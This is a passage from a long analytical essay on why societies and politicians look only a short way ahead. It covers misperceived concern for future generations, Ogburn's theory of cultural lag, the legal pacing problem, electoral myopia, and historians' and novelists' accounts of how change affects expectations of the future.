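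Law and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, a shared error in which people think their own view is rarer than it is. It could keep a common concern out of public life even if nobody opposes it. Suppose 60 of a village's 100 residents would pay for a sea wall to protect their great-grandchildren, but each will speak up only if they believe at least half the village agrees. If they all guess that only 40 agree, none of them will speak up. Their silence will then seem to confirm the guess, and a councillor who might have proposed the wall will drop the idea.

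Research on climate policy has found that people misjudge others' views. In The Conversation, Law and Syropoulos suggest that something similar happens with concern for future generations, since people rarely voice it in conversation, the media or politics. They have not yet measured how rarely people voice it, or shown that misjudging others' concern keeps people quiet.

If governments fail to look thirty years ahead, this error is probably too small to explain why. People guessed that the typical American's horizon for lawmaking was more than twelve generations, or over 300 years, when it was closer to 400. A politician who believed that voters wanted laws to take account of people in the 24th century would still have good reason to plan for 2060. The explanation works better if people underestimate how strongly others care about the future, which these questions don't measure.

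Averages also describe these answers poorly. On the question about society, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was as large as the average. If 70 of 100 people said 5 generations and the other 30 said 45, the average would be 17, though nobody gave an answer close to that. Someone who guessed that Americans would say 5 would be right about most of them, but the guess would count in the study as a large underestimate. Some of the gap may therefore come from people guessing the typical answer instead of the average.

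### Is stated concern cheap?

Respondents can tell a researcher that people in the year 2700 matter without giving anything up. Law and colleagues reply that respondents are unlikely to be faking concern to fit in, because they think others care less than they do. This is a fair answer to the worry about fitting in, but people also like to think well of themselves, and they can be sincere about a concern for which they would give up very little.

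Another paper by some of the same researchers provides a better test. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,876 Americans in five studies for *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*. The title refers to a principle of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy that decisions should consider the seventh generation to come.

The answers changed a lot with the form of the question. When people could enter any number, they said on average that society should consider about ten future generations, compared with 17 when the scale ran from 0 to 50. The question began by calling the protection of future generations a universal value, which should have pushed the answers up. People don't seem to have a definite number in mind, and a scale that runs to 50 may make large numbers seem normal.

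People showed even less concern for future generations when it came at the expense of the present one. In one of the studies, people divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and the next hundred. They gave more than half to the present, which left each future generation less than half a point on average. The points were imaginary, but Law and colleagues also cite experiments with real payoffs, in which people chose smaller benefits for the present over larger ones for future generations.

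On the moral circles scale, where concern for one generation takes nothing from another, the researchers reported that most people's concern covered about seven generations before falling to almost nothing. The drop was less sharp than that suggests, because the eighth generation still averaged 0.92 on the scale from 0 to 3, just below their cut-off of 1. The agreement with the Haudenosaunee principle therefore depends partly on their choice of cut-off.

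About a fifth of the Americans in this research showed hardly any less concern for more distant generations, and on average they still gave the fiftieth generation 1.22 points. Earlier studies found that people like this back up their concern by donating more to charities that work for the future.

The most likely interpretation is that the majority sincerely believe distant generations matter somewhat but would make only small sacrifices for them. That would explain how policy can be short-sighted despite widespread concern, even if everyone knew how much others cared. It would also limit how much societies could gain by correcting misperceptions of other people's concern, as Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) tried to do in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*.

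### Evidence from outside the United States

Law and colleagues studied only Americans, and they suspect that people may judge each other more accurately in countries that are less divided or that value long-term commitments more. The closest international evidence is a worldwide survey they cite, in which Andre and colleagues found that people underestimated public support for climate action, so the error is probably not unique to the United States. But that survey didn't ask about people living centuries from now.

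Europeans' mood about the future resembles Americans'. *The Optimism Gap*, a European survey by eupinions, found that 58% of people were pessimistic about their country's future. The share was 69% in France and 72% in Italy. Almost 40% of Finns expected their personal future to be better than the present, but only 18% expected this for Finland and 11% for humanity. Such pessimism could weaken support for long-term policy even among people who care about the future, because they may see little point in paying for such policy if they expect things to go wrong anyway. Still, 75% of Finns thought it was possible to influence the future.

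Sitra also asked whether local and regional decisions took enough account of long-term effects. Only 11% of citizens thought so, while 67% disagreed. Among 733 elected members of Finnish municipal and regional councils, who make these decisions, 23% thought so and 66% disagreed. Since most councillors agree with the public about the problem, ignorance of the need to look further ahead is unlikely to be why their decisions are short-sighted.

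## Why would laws and habits change more slowly than technology?

If Finnish councillors see the problem and still don't fix it, laws and customs may be slow to change whatever the people in charge believe. The best-known argument for this is the theory of cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn set out in *Social Change* (1922) and Toffler later borrowed.

### A growing stock of inventions

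Ogburn called a society's tools, machines, buildings and goods its "material culture". He thought inventors worked by combining things people already had, so each invention gave later inventors more to work with. Nobody could have invented the streetcar in the last ice age, for example, because nobody had the materials or the mechanical knowledge to make one.

Invention might speed up because the number of possible pairs of devices grows faster than the number of devices. Doubling the devices from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs are useless, but the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, a memorial to its first president, gives essentially the same reason why inventions should multiply. Ogburn compared the process to compound interest, though he expected it to go in jumps. Steam power, for example, led to a whole series of inventions,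 far more than the turbine did.

Ogburn and a colleague also compiled a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently (Godin, 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both came up with a telephone in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without Bell. Ogburn concluded that existing knowledge and equipment did more than individual genius to determine what people invented. If so, a society can't easily avoid an invention once the necessary knowledge and equipment exist.

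### Why the rules fall behind

People also need rules, such as customs, laws and forms of government, for using material things. Ogburn called these rules "adaptive culture" because they have to adjust when material conditions change. Some parts of culture are only partly adaptive. The family, for instance, adjusts to how people earn a living but also exists for affection.

Ogburn's first example of a lag was forestry. Clearing land freely made sense when the United States had few people and many trees. He thought the country should have begun conserving forests on a large scale by about 1875, but conservation only became extensive after 1904, so he put the lag at 25 years or more.

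Ogburn gave several reasons for such delays. Sometimes nobody has thought of a suitable rule or institution. He regarded juvenile courts and pension systems as "social inventions", and he thought that governments produced few of them. Even a well-known solution may spread slowly, and in his day most American state legislatures met only every two years. The people who need a change are often not the people who would have to approve it or pay for it. Habit, vested interests and the feeling that the usual way of doing things is the right one also help keep old rules in place.

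A rule can also survive in one field because it still works in others. Taking as much as possible as fast as possible remained a good policy in much of American business, which made it harder to give up in forestry.

Ogburn concluded that if inventions come faster and faster, and many of them leave some law or custom out of date, the lags will pile up. He thought enough might eventually build up that people would change many of the outdated laws and customs at once, in a revolution.

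### Half a century of industrial accidents

Ogburn tested the theory most carefully on accidents at work. Before factories and railways, accidents were few and the common law of negligence dealt with them fairly well. A man gored by a loose bull, for example, could sue whoever had carelessly let it out.

Industry made accidents far more common. Ogburn had no accident figures for 1870, so he estimated them. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade that year, and a 1913 rate of roughly one death a year per thousand such workers gave 3,500 deaths. More recent figures showed that for every death, about 30 injuries disabled someone for at least four weeks and 100 for a shorter time. He therefore estimated about 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones in 1870. For the forty years to 1910, he estimated 300,000 deaths.

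Few injured workers received much compensation. Employers could avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks by taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the victims received nothing, not even their medical expenses.

Workmen's compensation replaced these lawsuits with almost automatic payments, regardless of fault. Germany adopted it in 1884, but no American state had a general law in force before 1910. Ogburn judged that the United States had needed such laws since sometime between 1850 and 1870 but had not largely adopted them until about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

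His dates also show when different causes of delay mattered. A shortage of ideas could explain the wait until 1884, but not the next 25 years, when Americans could have copied Germany. Courts caused some of the later delay by striking down compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Once such laws began to survive, they spread quickly, from being in force in five states at the start of 1912 to 42 of the 48 ten years later.

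Most of the half-century therefore seems to have been D, the delay before a society takes a problem seriously. Legislators started late but were not especially slow at writing the laws.

### Who decides that a law is late?

Ogburn thought it unjust that workers should bear the whole cost of injuries that came largely from the nature of modern industry. Most people would now agree, but this is a moral judgement, and his measurement of the lag depends on it. An employer who believed that wages already compensated workers for the risk could have said that the law of 1870 suited industry and that there was no lag to measure.

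Even people who share Ogburn's view can get very different figures for the lag. If the need for compensation began in 1850, the lag to 1915 was 65 years. If it began in 1870, the lag was 45 years, and if we count from when Germany showed that the system could work, it was only 31.

Ogburn recognized that it is hard to judge how well a law fits its conditions. He asked of reforms such as workers' compensation and forest conservation, "who shall say that these adjustments are ideal?" He also noticed that an old law starts to look outdated as soon as someone thinks of a better one. But he argued that a lag doesn't require the law to be perfect before or after it. The law only has to fit conditions worse during the lag than before or after it, and a lag can be real even if its dates are vague.

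This is a good defence of the accident case, where the harm was large and the remedy soon won wide acceptance, but it works less well for some of his other examples. He suggested that American trade unions were behind the times because they organised by craft and not by industry, but admitted that this was how things looked from labour's point of view. Showing that a whole society was falling further behind would require adding up hundreds of such judgements, many much more disputed than the one about accidents.

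### Laws that come first

Critics also accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the belief that technology decides how society develops. Godin thinks the accusation is too easy. Ogburn wrote in 1933 that the social invention sometimes came first, and he later stressed that people had some choice. By 1957 he defined a cultural lag as what happens when one of two connected parts of culture changes earlier or more than the other. On that definition, a technology can lag behind a law, which made the theory easier to defend but meant that it no longer predicted which of the two would lag.

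The sociologist Neil Smelser objected to the idea that science always leads the law. His example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's decision against segregated schools. Social science evidence played a famous part in that case, but *Making Order* (Jasanoff, 2007) reports Smelser's view that it only supported a moral consensus that had been building for years.

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, argues more broadly that the story of law trailing behind technology hides how much law does to make technology possible. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that courts and legislatures could no more stop scientists exploring the unknown by denying patents than King Canute could command the tides. Jasanoff points out that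 he made the court sound powerless, even though its decision in effect created a new kind of commodity and opened the way to new investment and research. A California court later held that patients don't own the cells doctors remove from them, so researchers could profit from those cells without sharing the money.

Jasanoff argues that many people believe law only follows technology because law looks less inventive than it is. Judges have to justify their decisions by pointing to existing statutes and earlier cases, so they present new ideas as old ones, whereas scientists win prizes and patents for novelty and so have reason to advertise it.

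She and two colleagues applied the argument to gene editing in *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. American law requires publicly funded discoveries with economic potential to be developed commercially. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the research, has a right to intervene in the resulting patents but had never used it when the article was written. Earlier legal choices are therefore part of the reason biotechnology can reach the market faster than regulators can deal with it.

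Jasanoff's book *The Ethics of Invention* argues that legal protections usually arrive after the technology, according to Times Higher Education's review. But the University of Oxford's announcement of her *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* rejects the general view that law follows technology.

These two positions fit together if laws that help investors tend to come early and laws that protect other people tend to come late. Ogburn's own example, accident law, fits this pattern because judges adapted it to industry early on, in the employers' favour. He described accident law as an old custom that had survived into new conditions, but the employers' defences were fairly new. He dated the first British case to 1837 and the first American one to 1841, when industry was young.

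Britain also acted quickly against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines. The philosopher Peter French describes the episode in his foreword to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), starting with an attack in November 1811. By the following spring, Parliament had made machine-breaking punishable by death. A few striking cases don't establish a rule, but they show that legislatures can act quickly when a powerful group wants them to.

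### Does democracy have a speed limit?

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives a reason democratic decisions would be slow even if nobody gained from the delay. Citizens have to learn about a question, organise, listen to one another and reach a compromise, and better technology does little to speed this up. Technology and markets can keep speeding up, so democratic politics falls behind, which Rosa calls "desynchronisation". Ogburn hoped that societies could shorten their lags by adjusting faster, but if Rosa is right, they can do so only up to a point without giving up some democracy.

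Van Kersbergen's research proposal, *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, explains that Rosa's theory covers faster social change and a faster pace of life as well as technology. Jobs and family arrangements that used to change from one generation to the next now change within a single lifetime. Rosa links this to a "shrinking present", a shorter period over which past experience is a reliable guide.

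All this change produces more questions for governments to settle. Suppose a parliament can properly settle 50 questions a year. If 60 arise each year, it will have a backlog of 100 after ten years, even though it works as fast as before.

In *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration*, the political scientists van Kersbergen and Vis (2022) describe the resulting dilemma, in which governments can either make decisions faster but less democratically, or keep their democratic procedures and solve fewer problems. They compared how Denmark and the Netherlands had turned to digitalisation to escape this dilemma. Digital systems can help an office pay a benefit sooner, but it is less clear how they would help a parliament agree on who should receive it. A comparison of two governments' policies also cannot show that democracies in general are falling further behind.

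Some democracies seem to have chosen to legislate quickly. In July 2024 the Danish think tank Justitia reported that members of parliament were struggling with the number of bills and how fast they passed, and that the quality of legislation had suffered. According to a commentary published by the University of Southern Denmark, one member of a small party had been the party's spokesperson on all 42 subjects. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* argues that repeated crises have made democratic governments work fast.

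Democratic decisions can be sped up, and parliaments can pass laws very quickly. But when they do, they seem to lose the discussion beforehand, which was what worried Rosa. How much they lose may depend on how they organise themselves, and *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* argues that political choices can shape democracy's pace.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a narrower version of the argument, called the "pacing problem", which is the subject of the book by Marchant and colleagues. The claim is that innovation is accelerating while rule-making slows down, so the gap between them widens.

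If technology accelerated, the gap would widen even if rule-making kept a steady pace. Suppose regulators always need four years to write a rule. If a new generation of the technology appears every four years, the rule will be one generation out of date when it is finished. If a new generation appears every two years, the rule will be two generations out of date, and if one appears every year, it will be four. If regulators also slow down and take eight years, a rule for technology that changes every year will be eight generations out of date.

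In the book's introduction, the legal scholar Andrew Askland uses privacy law as the main example and writes that regulators often describe a version of a technology that is already out of date. To address this, lawmakers could avoid mentioning particular technologies, which the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues may work for the technologies that exist when a law is written, but not as technology changes. She would rather have institutions that keep the law fair and effective over time. Regulators could also act earlier, but then they would have to choose rules before they knew a technology's effects, which is one side of the Collingridge dilemma.

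Askland cites the rapid growth of scientific and technical knowledge as evidence of acceleration. But as McCarthy told Toffler, this growth needn't change daily life much. Most laws, such as those on theft, are about how people live, so they don't need rewriting whenever scientific knowledge grows.

How quickly people adopt a product is closer to what matters to a regulator. Van Kersbergen notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. Ogburn was used to much longer intervals. In 1933 he and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan estimated that an invention typically took 33 years to go from origin to being ready for sale. He later argued that inventions came into full use slowly enough to leave time for study and planning.

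These intervals aren't directly comparable, because one ends where the other begins. Researchers had worked on language models for years before ChatGPT, so its fast adoption doesn't mean society had only two months' warning. But the fast adoption left almost no time for anyone who waited for widespread use before starting to write rules.

There is little direct evidence on whether law-making has slowed down. Comparable data on many parliaments have long been scarce, and researchers have usually reported measures such as the average number of days a bill takes in a single parliament. Van Kersbergen wants to study eight democracies over time because he finds the existing work on acceleration and democracy "too theoretical and speculative to inspire solid empirical research".

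Measuring how long bills take to pass would also miss much of the delay. In the American accident case, the longest delay came before there was a successful bill. A parliament could pass every bill within a month and still act forty years after a law was needed. A bill may also take three years because legislators are improving it, and there is no agreed standard for weighing speed against quality.

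The claim that rule-making is slowing, which is half of the pacing problem, remains largely unproven. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that rules often arrive after the harm they were meant to prevent.

### Elections and the long term

Legislators may also put off preparing because it wins them few votes. Askland remarks that they are often more concerned with re-election than with matters of great public importance. Suppose a mayor with a four-year term is considering a barrier against a flood that has a 5% chance of happening each year. Over forty years, the chance of at least one flood is about 87%, so the barrier may be well worth building. But the chance of a flood before the next election is only about 19%, so the mayor will probably have to defend the cost to voters who have not yet seen any benefit.

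Some of the best evidence that voters create this incentive comes from American disaster spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared government spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage.

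Voters may care about the future but find a relief payment easier to notice than a flood that did no harm. Either way, the effect on a politician's next election is the same. Voters may be even less likely to reward preparation for a new technology, because most of them have seen a flood but not the harm the technology could do.

Elections can't easily explain why political horizons would have shrunk since the 1960s, because members of the US House of Representatives have served two-year terms since 1789. Faster technology might give short-sighted politicians more reason to act, since they would still be in office when its effects arrived. But if voters mainly reward politicians for relieving harm rather than preventing it, those politicians will still do better by waiting until the damage is visible.

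## Does rapid change hide the future, or does life feel too stable to expect any?

Elections may make politicians short-sighted, but they don't explain why novelists or voters would look less far ahead. One explanation is that life now changes so fast that nobody can picture what comes next. Another is that life has changed so little in recent decades that people have stopped expecting it to. A third, which doesn't depend on the pace of change, is that people have heard too many promises about the future that came to nothing. The counts of books, films and searches showed no clear overall decline in attention to the future, so these may be explanations for something that has only partly happened.

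### How change separated the future from the past

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck gave the best-known account of how change affects expectations. In *Futures Past* (Koselleck, 2004), a collection first published in German in 1979, he distinguished the "space of experience" from the "horizon of expectation". The space of experience is the past as it remains present in people, through their memories, what others have taught them and habits they no longer notice. The horizon of expectation is the future as it is present in their hopes, fears and calculations. Koselleck illustrated the horizon with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already on the horizon. A listener looks up the word and finds that a horizon is a line that retreats as one approaches it.

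In the 18th century, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe, and they mostly expected their lives to resemble their parents' lives. Harvests varied, but new tools spread too slowly to disrupt the way people lived. Christians did expect a complete transformation, the end of the world, but ordinary farm life gave them no evidence against it. When one prophecy failed, the next prophet could argue that the end must now be closer.

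Worldly forecasters also relied on the past. Machiavelli advised anyone who wanted to know the future to study history, because human affairs always resemble earlier ones. Koselleck argues that this approach had broken down by about 1800, after three centuries of discoveries and then the French Revolution. Immanuel Kant rejected the idea that things would always stay as they were, and expected a better future partly because he thought there ought to be one. The publisher Friedrich Perthes marvelled that grandfathers, fathers and sons from the incompatible worlds of 1750, 1789 and 1815 were all alive at the same time. The French poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine wrote in 1851 that he had lived under eight systems of rule.

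Experience had become a much worse guide, but people imagined the future more, and coined words such as "republicanism", "socialism" and "communism" for societies that hardly anyone had lived in. Koselleck wrote, "The lesser the experience, the greater the expectation." In the period he studied, fast change seems to have made people think more about the future, which counts against the idea that fast change is enough to hide it.

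### A shorter present

The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe offers a reason why speed might eventually have a different effect. The subtitle of Lübbe's *Im Zug der Zeit*, which came out in 1992, means "a shortened stay in the present". By "the present" he means the period over which Lübbe thinks life and work stay reasonably stable. As innovations come faster, this period contracts in both directions. The world of twenty years ago looks strange sooner, and the world twenty years ahead becomes harder to infer from this one. A typesetter who trained in 1950 could expect to use much the same skills in 1965, but a web designer who trained in 2000 could not have expected that for 2015. (This is the idea behind the "shrinking present" in Rosa's *Social Acceleration*.)

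Lübbe also asked why a civilisation so devoted to progress has so many museums and protected buildings. He answered that innovation makes more things outdated, and sooner, which leaves more of the recent past to preserve. If he is right, interest in history is a side effect of rapid change and needn't mean that people have turned away from the future.

The French historian François Hartog is more pessimistic. In *Regimes of Historicity*, published in French in 2003, he argued that European societies looked mainly to the past for guidance until the French Revolution, and then mainly to the future until about 1989. Since then, he thinks, the present has crowded out both, which is the strongest form of presentism. In the early 1980s, the American critic Fredric Jameson had similarly described a society living "in a perpetual present and in a perpetual change". *Stories about the Future* (Hollinger,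 2006) applied that phrase to science fiction.

Hartog's second turning point is 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell, a political event rather than a technological one. If people stopped looking to the future for guidance when communism collapsed, the loss of a political hope explains this at least as well as the speed of change does.

### Gibson's volatile present

In William Gibson's novel *Pattern Recognition* (2003), Hubertus Bigend, who runs an advertising agency, argues that rapid change hides the future. He says earlier generations could imagine a future in full because their "now" lasted longer, but "we have no future because our present is too volatile." He thinks people can only manage risks and sketch scenarios for the present moment.

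Bigend is a rather sinister businessman, so his opinions needn't be Gibson's. But in Nowness' *William Gibson The Future Now*, Gibson himself says that we have "a very short present", and that proof of cold fusion or news of a deadly flu could overturn every forecast overnight. His novels' settings have also moved closer to the present. According to The Paris Review's *The Art of Fiction No. 211*, he set his first three novels decades ahead, the next three only a few years ahead, and each of the three after that in the year before he wrote it.

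Gibson has also given a reason unrelated to speed: people don't all live in the same present, so they aren't all heading into the same future. Such a society may lack a common picture of the next century even if many of its members look far ahead.

The main problem with the argument is that earlier periods were volatile too. Gibson told The Paris Review that in 1981 nearly every intelligent person assumed the world could end on any given day. He considered it optimistic to give *Neuromancer* a nuclear war that stopped after a few cities. It is hard to think of a less stable time, yet he was writing about distant decades then.

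Complaints like Bigend's also go back to at least the 1930s. Hollinger quotes H. G. Wells, who wrote in 1938 that when you write prophetic books, "all the while events are overtaking you". Five years earlier, Wells had published *The Shape of Things to Come*, a history of the future that runs to 2106. In 1966, when people were supposedly confident about the year 2000, the critic Frank Kermode wrote that his age had no predictable relation to the future.

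The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had a related idea, that machines more intelligent than people would put an opaque wall across the future. The wall comes from change that hasn't happened yet, so it could block the view even from a calm present. Some novelists have written about what lies beyond it anyway. Greg Egan set *Schild's Ladder* 20,000 years ahead, long after human beings have died out and left more capable successors. Hollinger treats the novel as a sign of trouble with the future because it has no place for people like us. But an author who can picture that world is looking very far ahead and expecting enormous change.

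### How long does a plan last?

Some of Bigend's argument survives these objections, and a simple model shows which part. Suppose the assumptions behind a plan have a chance *p* of failing each year. The probability that they hold for *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. The plan's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having failed, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) years.

| Chance of failing each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years |
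|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 82% | 55% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 11% | 0.1% |

A college might consider spending money now on a thirty-year plan to train people for one trade, which will pay off only if its assumptions hold throughout. If the assumptions have a 2% chance of failing each year, the payoff must be about twice the cost for the plan to be worth making. At 10% the payoff must be about 24 times the cost, and at 20% about 800 times. So when life becomes more volatile, sensible people will make fewer detailed plans for the distant future, and it would be unfair to call them short-sighted for it.

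But *p* is the chance that a particular set of assumptions fails, and a failed assumption is itself a change. At 20% a year, the college's assumptions have a 99.9% chance of failing within thirty years. Anyone who believes the present is that volatile should expect the world to be very different in thirty years, even if they can't say how.

Volatility also doesn't make large outcomes matter less. Suppose a city has a 5% chance of suffering a disaster in the next thirty years that would cost it £1 billion. Leaving interest aside, a measure certain to prevent the disaster is worth up to £50 million, and the city can work that out without knowing the year or the sequence of events. Consolati (2023), in *Technology, Accelerated History, and the Plurality of Historical Times*, finds a similar tension in Koselleck's work, in which fast technological change makes political planning more necessary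 even though the plans keep falling behind.

People can also make plans that depend on fewer assumptions. If a plan has ten independent assumptions, each with a 2% chance of failing in a year, its half-life is only 3.4 years. With two such assumptions, it would be 17 years, even though the world would be changing just as fast. Some assumptions are also much safer than others, which is why Brand could say more about farming a century ahead than about the Web ten months ahead.

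William Gibson's *Neuromancer* is a good example of a general expectation about the future outlasting a technical one. Gibson knew little about computing, and a more scientifically minded science fiction writer told him that the book's digital world could never exist because there would never be enough bandwidth. Bandwidth then grew enormously, and a future broadly like the one in the book turned out to be possible.

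### A world that seems to have settled down

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people don't expect radical change because they see too little of it. From his reading of 20th-century history, he concluded that people between about 1900 and 1970 took the possibility of a radically different future much more seriously than educated Americans do now. After 1918, they talked about abolishing war. John Maynard Keynes and Bertrand Russell speculated that people would work far fewer hours. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill pressed for the navy to switch from coal to oil because of where he thought the technology was going. Shlegeris knows of almost no recent politician who has built a reputation on that kind of foresight.

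He attributes this to the radical change these people had already lived through. Someone who was 50 in 1945 had seen centuries-old empires collapse, communism take over Russia, two world wars, and the spread of cars and radio. A 50-year-old American today has seen phones, the internet and social media, which Shlegeris considers important but easier to ignore. So Americans tend to assume that states will be stable and the future will be like the present. He suspects that even many of those who call climate change apocalyptic picture a somewhat worse version of ordinary life.

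Judging the chance of upheaval from personal experience is reasonable if the past is a fair sample. Someone whose way of life has been overturned three times in fifty years might expect it to happen about twice more in the next thirty. Someone who has never seen such a change will find it far-fetched. But fifty years without one are weak evidence about changes that happen once a century.

Shlegeris's view fits the stagnation thesis, the claim that progress itself slowed in about the 1970s. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its easiest sources of growth, such as free land, the first expansion of schooling and the great inventions of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The typical American family's income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973 and grew much more slowly afterwards. The investor Peter Thiel claims more narrowly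 that almost all recent advances have been in computing, while the physical world has barely changed.

Cowen wrote before current AI systems existed, so his thesis describes the decades from 1973 to about 2010 better than the present. But if many people formed their expectations in those decades, they may still be acting on them. Even Gibson told The Paris Review that Americans might be forgiven for thinking change had slowed, partly because their government no longer built anything on the scale of rural electrification or the highways.

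### Was it really so quiet?

Several people replied that Shlegeris had underrated recent change. A 50-year-old American has also seen the fall of the Soviet Union, the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. Computers became common only in the 1980s and 1990s, and they are surely at least as noticeable a change as radios. Others pointed out that nobody had sequenced a human genome before this century, and that gene editing with CRISPR is newer still.

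These replies show that a lot has happened, but Shlegeris's argument depends on what people notice. A washing machine changes a household's routine as soon as it arrives, and one person recalled a grandmother's awe at hers. A vaccine prevents an illness that the family might never have had, so their routine stays the same. Biology could therefore advance a great deal with little noticeable effect on everyday life, as McCarthy argued about nuclear power and the light switch.

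A more serious objection is that Shlegeris may be comparing the best-remembered predictions of the past with the average opinion of today. Plenty of people now predict drastic change, such as the end of American democracy, the collapse of civilisation through climate change, or a "fourth industrial revolution". We remember Keynes and Churchill because they were important, and have forgotten most of their contemporaries. Many of those people may have expected next year to be like last year, but no one surveyed the general public about the distant future in 1910.

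Another possible explanation is that the audience has aged. The median American was about 30 or younger for most of the 20th century and is now about 39, and older people may prefer things to stay as they are. They have also become richer relative to the rest of the population, with the average wealth of Americans aged 75 and over rising from 5% above the national average in 1983 to 58% above it in 2022. Hollinger mentions a similar argument about science fiction. In 2001 Judith Berman read a sample of recent stories from the magazine *Asimov's* and found them full of nostalgia and fear of ageing, which she linked to the genre's ageing baby boomers. Hollinger doubts that the authors' age explains the novels she discusses.

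Population ageing probably has only a small direct effect on how many people think far ahead. In the Institute for the Future's survey, 53% of all adults and 75% of older people rarely or never thought thirty years ahead. If older people were a fifth of the sample, the figure for everyone else would be 47.5%. With older people as only a tenth of the sample, the overall figure would have been about 50%, so doubling their share raises it by less than three percentage points. Ageing could still matter more through votes, money and the media than through the average person's thoughts.

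### Promises that came to nothing

Some replies to Shlegeris pointed to disappointment instead. Hitler, Stalin and Mao had some of the 20th century's most ambitious plans for a new society, and after they had killed so many people, it was reasonable to distrust anyone who claimed to know where history was going. Historians also became warier of grand theories. The nuclear war that people feared and expected never happened either. A person could have learned from all this that dramatic predictions, hopeful or frightening, are usually wrong.

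The gentler predictions were not very accurate either. In 1928 governments signed a pact renouncing war, eleven years before the Second World War began in Europe. In 1930 Keynes suggested that people might work fifteen hours a week by 2030, and with four years left, most full-time employees still work more than twice that. Gibson remembers 1967 as a time when young people thought everything was about to change "in some Rapture-like way". By 1981 he was making fun of the gleaming, jet-propelled future imagined in the 1930s in his story "The Gernsback Continuum".

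Koselleck anticipated something like this. If expectations grow when people have no experience of what they hope for, they should shrink once people have tried it. In 1790 people could hope for almost anything from republicanism, but citizens of an actual republic know about its budgets and scandals. He thought greater experience would make people more cautious while leaving the future more open, and that this might mark the end of the modern belief in continual progress.

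However, disappointment explains a loss of hope more easily than a loss of interest, because the Finns in Sitra's surveys became more pessimistic about the future but stayed interested in it.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions, so in principle we can test them against each other.

| Explanation | Periods | Countries | Age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
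| Change is too fast | People look less far ahead when daily life is changing fastest | People in fast-changing countries look less far ahead | People whose work and surroundings change most, often the young, have the shortest horizons |
| Life feels too stable | People expect less change after several calm decades, and more after upheaval | People in fast-changing countries expect more change | People who have lived through upheaval expect more change than those who haven't |
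| Promises failed | Hope falls after a great disappointment, whatever the pace of change | Hope falls most where leaders promised most and failed | People who once believed the promises lose more hope than those too young to have heard them |

The historical evidence gives the least support to the idea that rapid change hides the future. McCarthy thought daily life changed fastest between about 1890 and 1930. Gernsback's novel set in 2660, Keynes's essay about 2030 and Wells's history up to 2106 all date from those years or just after, and io9 found that stories set in the far future peaked in the 1930s. This is what Shlegeris would expect. But io9's stories began to move closer to the present in the 1940s, about thirty years before Cowen's slowdown, and the far future came back in the 2000s, when the slowdown was supposedly still going on. Disappointment after two world wars might explain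 the shift in the 1940s, but not the one in the 2000s.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Hillis's remark about China and India suggested that fast change doesn't always hide the future. Kelly's theory doesn't explain this well, because China was changing faster than the United States and should have lost interest in the future first. China also doesn't fit the idea that failed utopias destroy hope. It suffered one of the worst such failures under Mao, yet people there were far more optimistic than the British in the 2015 YouGov poll, perhaps because incomes had been rising for decades. Still, Hillis's impression and a poll about mood are weak evidence about how people imagine the future.

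The link between a country's wealth and its searches for the coming year may support a modest version of Bigend's argument. People in rich countries usually have steadier incomes and institutions, so their plans for next year are more likely to survive. But it isn't clear that people in richer countries also search further ahead, and other advantages of wealth, rather than stability, could explain the link.

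The evidence on age is still inconclusive, since older people may look less far ahead only because they have fewer years left. To test Shlegeris's explanation, researchers would have to ask people of different ages how much they expect the world to change in the next thirty years, and compare those who have lived through a war, a revolution or the loss of an industry with those who haven't.

The explanations may also conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different things. Volatility limits how far ahead people can plan in detail, a quiet life reduces how much change they expect, and broken promises reduce their hope. All three could affect the same person. A warehouse worker may not know next month's shifts, may assume that 2050 will be much like today, and may have stopped believing politicians who say it will be better. Torres and Rosa (2021), in *Acceleration theory,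 temporal regimes, and politics today*, discuss part of this condition as "frenetic standstill", in which people have to run faster every year just to stay in place.

AI could show which explanation is right more clearly than any of this history. Shlegeris suspects that people in the early 20th century would have found claims about transformative AI easier to believe than people do today. If he is right, people should begin to expect much more change once AI has visibly altered their own work, whereas if Bigend is right, the same experience should make them stop trying to imagine the future. One person who replied to Shlegeris expects people to be convinced quickly, and compared the present to January 2020, when many people laughed at warnings about Covid two months before governments were closing schools and shops.

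## When did technology get ahead of public debate?

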